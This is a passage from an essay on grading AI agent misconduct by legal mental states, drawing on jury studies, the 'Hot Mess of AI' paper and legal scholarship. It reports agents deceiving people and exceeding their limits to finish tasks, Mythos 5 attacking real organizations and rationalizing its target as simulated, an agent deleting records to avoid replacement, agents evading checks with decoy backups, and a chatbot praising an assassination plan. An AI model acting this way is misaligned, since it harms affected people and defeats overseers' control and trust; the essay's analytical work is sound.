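| Grade | Evidence required | Main way of getting it wrong | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent stops, or changes its method, when the harm is already certain or has become impossible | Mistaking a side effect or a habit for an aim | Withdraw the agent until developers find what produced the aim, then retrain |
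| Knowledge | Before acting, the agent had established that the harm was practically certain | Assuming that it used everything in its input | Restrict its access, then retrain it to give the harm more weight |
| Recklessness | It registered a serious risk at the time, for instance in its chain of thought | Creating the doubt by asking about it afterward | Require a check or approval before irreversible steps, and retrain |
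| Negligence | A competent professional would have noticed the risk, and the agent does better when reminded | Judging with hindsight | Repair the instructions and warnings, or use a more capable model |
| No fault | It took reasonable care but had false information or faulty tools | Accepting an excuse that the agent made up | Repair the environment and leave the model alone |

Motive and stakes can both change the response to misconduct. An agent that destroys records because a user told it to may need different training from one that does so to avoid replacement. A negligent agent that controls a power grid may have to be withdrawn at once, while an agent that purposely cheats at a practice puzzle can stay in a sandbox for study.

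The first row also requires more than a grade. METR wants investigators to have access to training data so they can find out whether particular training runs rewarded the misconduct. They could also remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. That may take weeks or months, which is a reason to restrict an agent before the investigation ends.

### Can people apply the grades?

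Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, wrote thirty stories, each three sentences long, about a man named John who causes harm. In one, he leaves wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, one for each grade and one in which John was blameless, and only the middle sentence changed. The researchers gave 201 people the legal definitions and asked them to choose the one that fitted John's state of mind.

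| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 78 percent |
| Knowledge | 50 percent |
| Recklessness | 40 percent |
| Negligence | 48 percent |
| Blameless | 88 percent |

Guessing would have produced about 20 percent in each row. Other participants rated how much John should be punished, on a scale from 0 to 9. When given no definitions, they punished purpose most, negligence less and blameless conduct least, as the Code assumes. But they gave knowledge and recklessness significantly different punishments in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. The confusion remained when people read the definitions first, kept them on the screen or practiced sorting the stories.

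The wording may have made the task harder. In some reckless versions John realized that the harm was "very likely", which is close to the "almost certainly" of some knowing ones. Nine criminal law professors still sorted the stories with 84 percent accuracy, so training probably helps. But the stories stated what John was thinking, and an investigator of an AI agent has to work that out first. *Decoding Guilty Minds*, a later study by Ginther and Shen, found that people with little or no training applied the grades largely as the Code assumes, but that people tend to think recklessness is enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

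Confusing knowledge with recklessness is serious in a murder trial but matters less to an engineer, because in both cases the agent saw the danger and the responses in the table are similar. Graders could avoid some of the confusion by writing down the probability the agent seems to have assigned to the harm, such as 60 or 99 percent, before choosing a label. Mistaking recklessness for negligence would do more damage, since an engineer might then keep adding warnings the agent has already seen and disregarded.

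People also judge intention partly by whether they approve of the result. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a program after learning that it will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Eighty-two percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed the story so that the program would help the environment, and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

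A grader could make the same error with the agent that deletes a folder only to free disk space, knowing that the client will lose the records. The grader may call the loss the agent's purpose because the loss is bad. A company could test for this by giving half its graders the original log and the other half an identical log except that the client wanted the records destroyed. If many more graders say the loss was the agent's purpose when it harmed the client, they are judging purpose by the result.

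*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, tested whether people would find a guilty mind in a machine. Its 513 participants judged a human, a group or a robot that knowingly took a risk of serious harm. They attributed recklessness and blame to all three to a similar degree. When they could say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they mostly didn't. They also blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't, perhaps because they sensed that the people responsible might otherwise escape blame.

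Another experiment by Kneer and Stuart, with 347 participants, supports that worry. In its scenario, an AI system risked poisoning people with a new fertilizer. The more sophisticated the system's abilities seemed, the more readily participants called it reckless, and the results suggested that they shifted blame from the user to the system. So people are willing to apply these grades to machines, but that is poor evidence that a particular machine had the state of mind. A company that publishes a grade for its agent should publish a separate finding about the humans involved, or readers may assume the grade covers them too.

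### Do AI failures come from aims at all?

The grades would be of little use if AI failures were mostly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far language models' errors follow a consistent pattern. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is consistent (such as choosing the same wrong answer every time), and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every error is the same and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

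The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though about as many were correct. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

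Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, negligence would be a common grade and purpose would be rare. Some failures might also fit no grade, because the agent had nothing that corresponded to an aim or an expectation.

Several forum posts dispute this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning. A commenter on that post asked how agents could be growing less coherent when the industry values their ability to work coherently for longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments do not establish its conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation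 but says that a single measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and fixes.

RobertM's objection is important for grading, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a share *p* of its runs, and we count harm as 1 and no harm as 0. The average error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*

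In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. By this measure, its misconduct was 79 percent incoherent. Yet its attack on the public software project followed one plan over many steps. A man who attacks his neighbor one evening in five is inconsistent, but he still acts purposely each time. Variation between runs makes an agent's next act harder to predict, but it does not show that a particular act had no aim.

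Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit. They think the training objectives for their tasks were close to what developers wanted, and they worry that where an objective is badly specified, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. An agent that earns points for appearing to finish a task has a badly specified objective. They also tested models from 2025, and newer ones can work alone for much longer.

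Evidence from more realistic work is mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This pattern fits agents whose aims last for one task better than it fits random failure or a permanent plot. Such an aim is enough for a finding of purpose, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do in its next task.

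The division into bias and variance can still help an engineer choose a remedy. Suppose a single copy of an agent wrongly decides to delete a folder 10 percent of the time. If five copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.9 percent of the time. If all five have learned the goal of deleting the folder, or are all misled by the same label, voting doesn't help. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance and left bias unchanged. They warn that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again. The copies would therefore have to vote before the folder is deleted.

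### When the careless agent is the more dangerous one

Blame falls from purpose to negligence, but danger need not. One careless administrator can lose only so many folders, while a company can run a million copies of a careless agent. If each copy deletes ten folders a day and wrongly destroys an only copy in one of every 10,000 deletions, clients lose

1,000,000 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 folders a day

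Suppose a rival model destroys records on purpose, but in only one of every million deletions. At the same scale, it would destroy ten folders a day. The rival deserves the more serious grade because it acts on purpose, even though it does a hundredth of the damage.

Copies of a model also share their faults. If a software update changes how backups are labeled, a thousand copies of an agent might all make the same mistake at once, which would rarely happen with a thousand human administrators.

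The grade becomes useful again when the company adds a safeguard. An automatic search for backups might catch 99 percent of the careless deletions and reduce the losses from 1,000 a day to ten. The purposeful agent might get around the same search half the time, by making a worthless copy for it to find, and still destroy five. Shah and colleagues similarly expect severe harm to be much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. That is plausible for errors that testers can reproduce, but less so for errors that arise in conditions no one thought to test.

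A company should therefore record the grade separately from the expected harm. It can use the expected harm to decide which problem to deal with first, and the grade to help work out what kind of fix will last.

### Punishing AI

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), take seriously the idea of convicting an AI system when no person is criminally to blame for what it did. They think a conviction could publicly condemn the harm and give victims some recognition, and that losing a valuable system could make its developers and owners more careful.

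One objection is that a machine has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that the law could attribute a person's state of mind to the machine, as it does with companies, or use strict liability. The law could also look for functional equivalents of a guilty mind. A system that monitors its progress toward a result and adjusts its conduct to achieve it does much of what a person with that purpose does.

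They still advise against punishing AI. A conviction might draw attention away from the people who could have prevented the harm, weaken public respect for criminal law and encourage claims that AI systems should have rights. They prefer wider civil liability and modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people. Krook also considers holding AI agents themselves responsible and finds the idea unsatisfying in practice.

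Their argument allows for grading without punishment, because most of the drawbacks they describe come from convicting a system, not from an engineer's finding that it destroyed something on purpose.

### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose using criminal law before harm occurs. They argue that developers should design agents for high-stakes work, especially in government, to refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it. They also propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights.

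An AI agent instructed to obey the law needs a way to interpret offenses that require intent. If a machine can never intend anything, it can never commit fraud or spoofing, and telling it to obey those laws would not restrict it at all. The simplest solution is to have the agent check whether its plan would be a crime if a person carried it out with the same information and the same goal. A trading agent that planned to place a large order and cancel it before anyone could accept would then have to stop.

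Grading by intent works best when the agent makes an explicit plan and can examine it. It is harder when harmful conduct comes from a habit. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin. The chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise" when he described it. Krook thinks a person who said such things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. In English law that offense requires an intention to assist or encourage, and a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything may have no plan in which such an intention would appear. A law-following chatbot would need a broader rule against encouraging violence, one that applies whatever the chatbot is trying to achieve.

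Letting an agent judge its own intent is also risky. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its target was simulated, and an agent could similarly describe a forbidden plan in innocent terms. A second system could compare the plan with what the agent does, for example by counting how many of the trading agent's orders were likely to be filled. When the stakes are high enough, a fixed prohibition that ignores intent would be safer.

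### Grading without desert

If an AI system has no experiences and no interests, it can't deserve to suffer, so retribution, the oldest reason for grading, doesn't apply. Several other reasons still do, above all prevention. Restricting or withdrawing an agent serves the same purpose as imprisoning a dangerous person. Retraining may reform an agent more reliably than prison reforms people, though developers have to check that the agent hasn't merely learned to hide the behavior.

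Deterrence changes more, because retraining alters an agent's dispositions directly, whether or not it fears a penalty. A threat could influence an agent that predicts how its developer will respond, but the agent might react by trying to avoid detection. Penalties can still deter the people who build and run agents, and an honest grade helps establish what they should have known before the next incident.

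Fair warning is also worth keeping because clear limits reduced misconduct in several of the tests with Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they make the remaining violations easier to interpret. The grade matters to victims too. Hugging Face's staff had reason to ask whether the agents were targeting their company or only going through it to reach something else, because the answer affects what they need to protect.

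Punishment also may not exceed what the offender deserves, so a court may not imprison a careless driver for life, even if that would make the roads safer. This limit doesn't protect an agent without interests, so a developer could withdraw one after a single trivial error without wronging it. The developer should still hesitate, because withdrawing the agent could harm the people who rely on it and its replacement could be worse.
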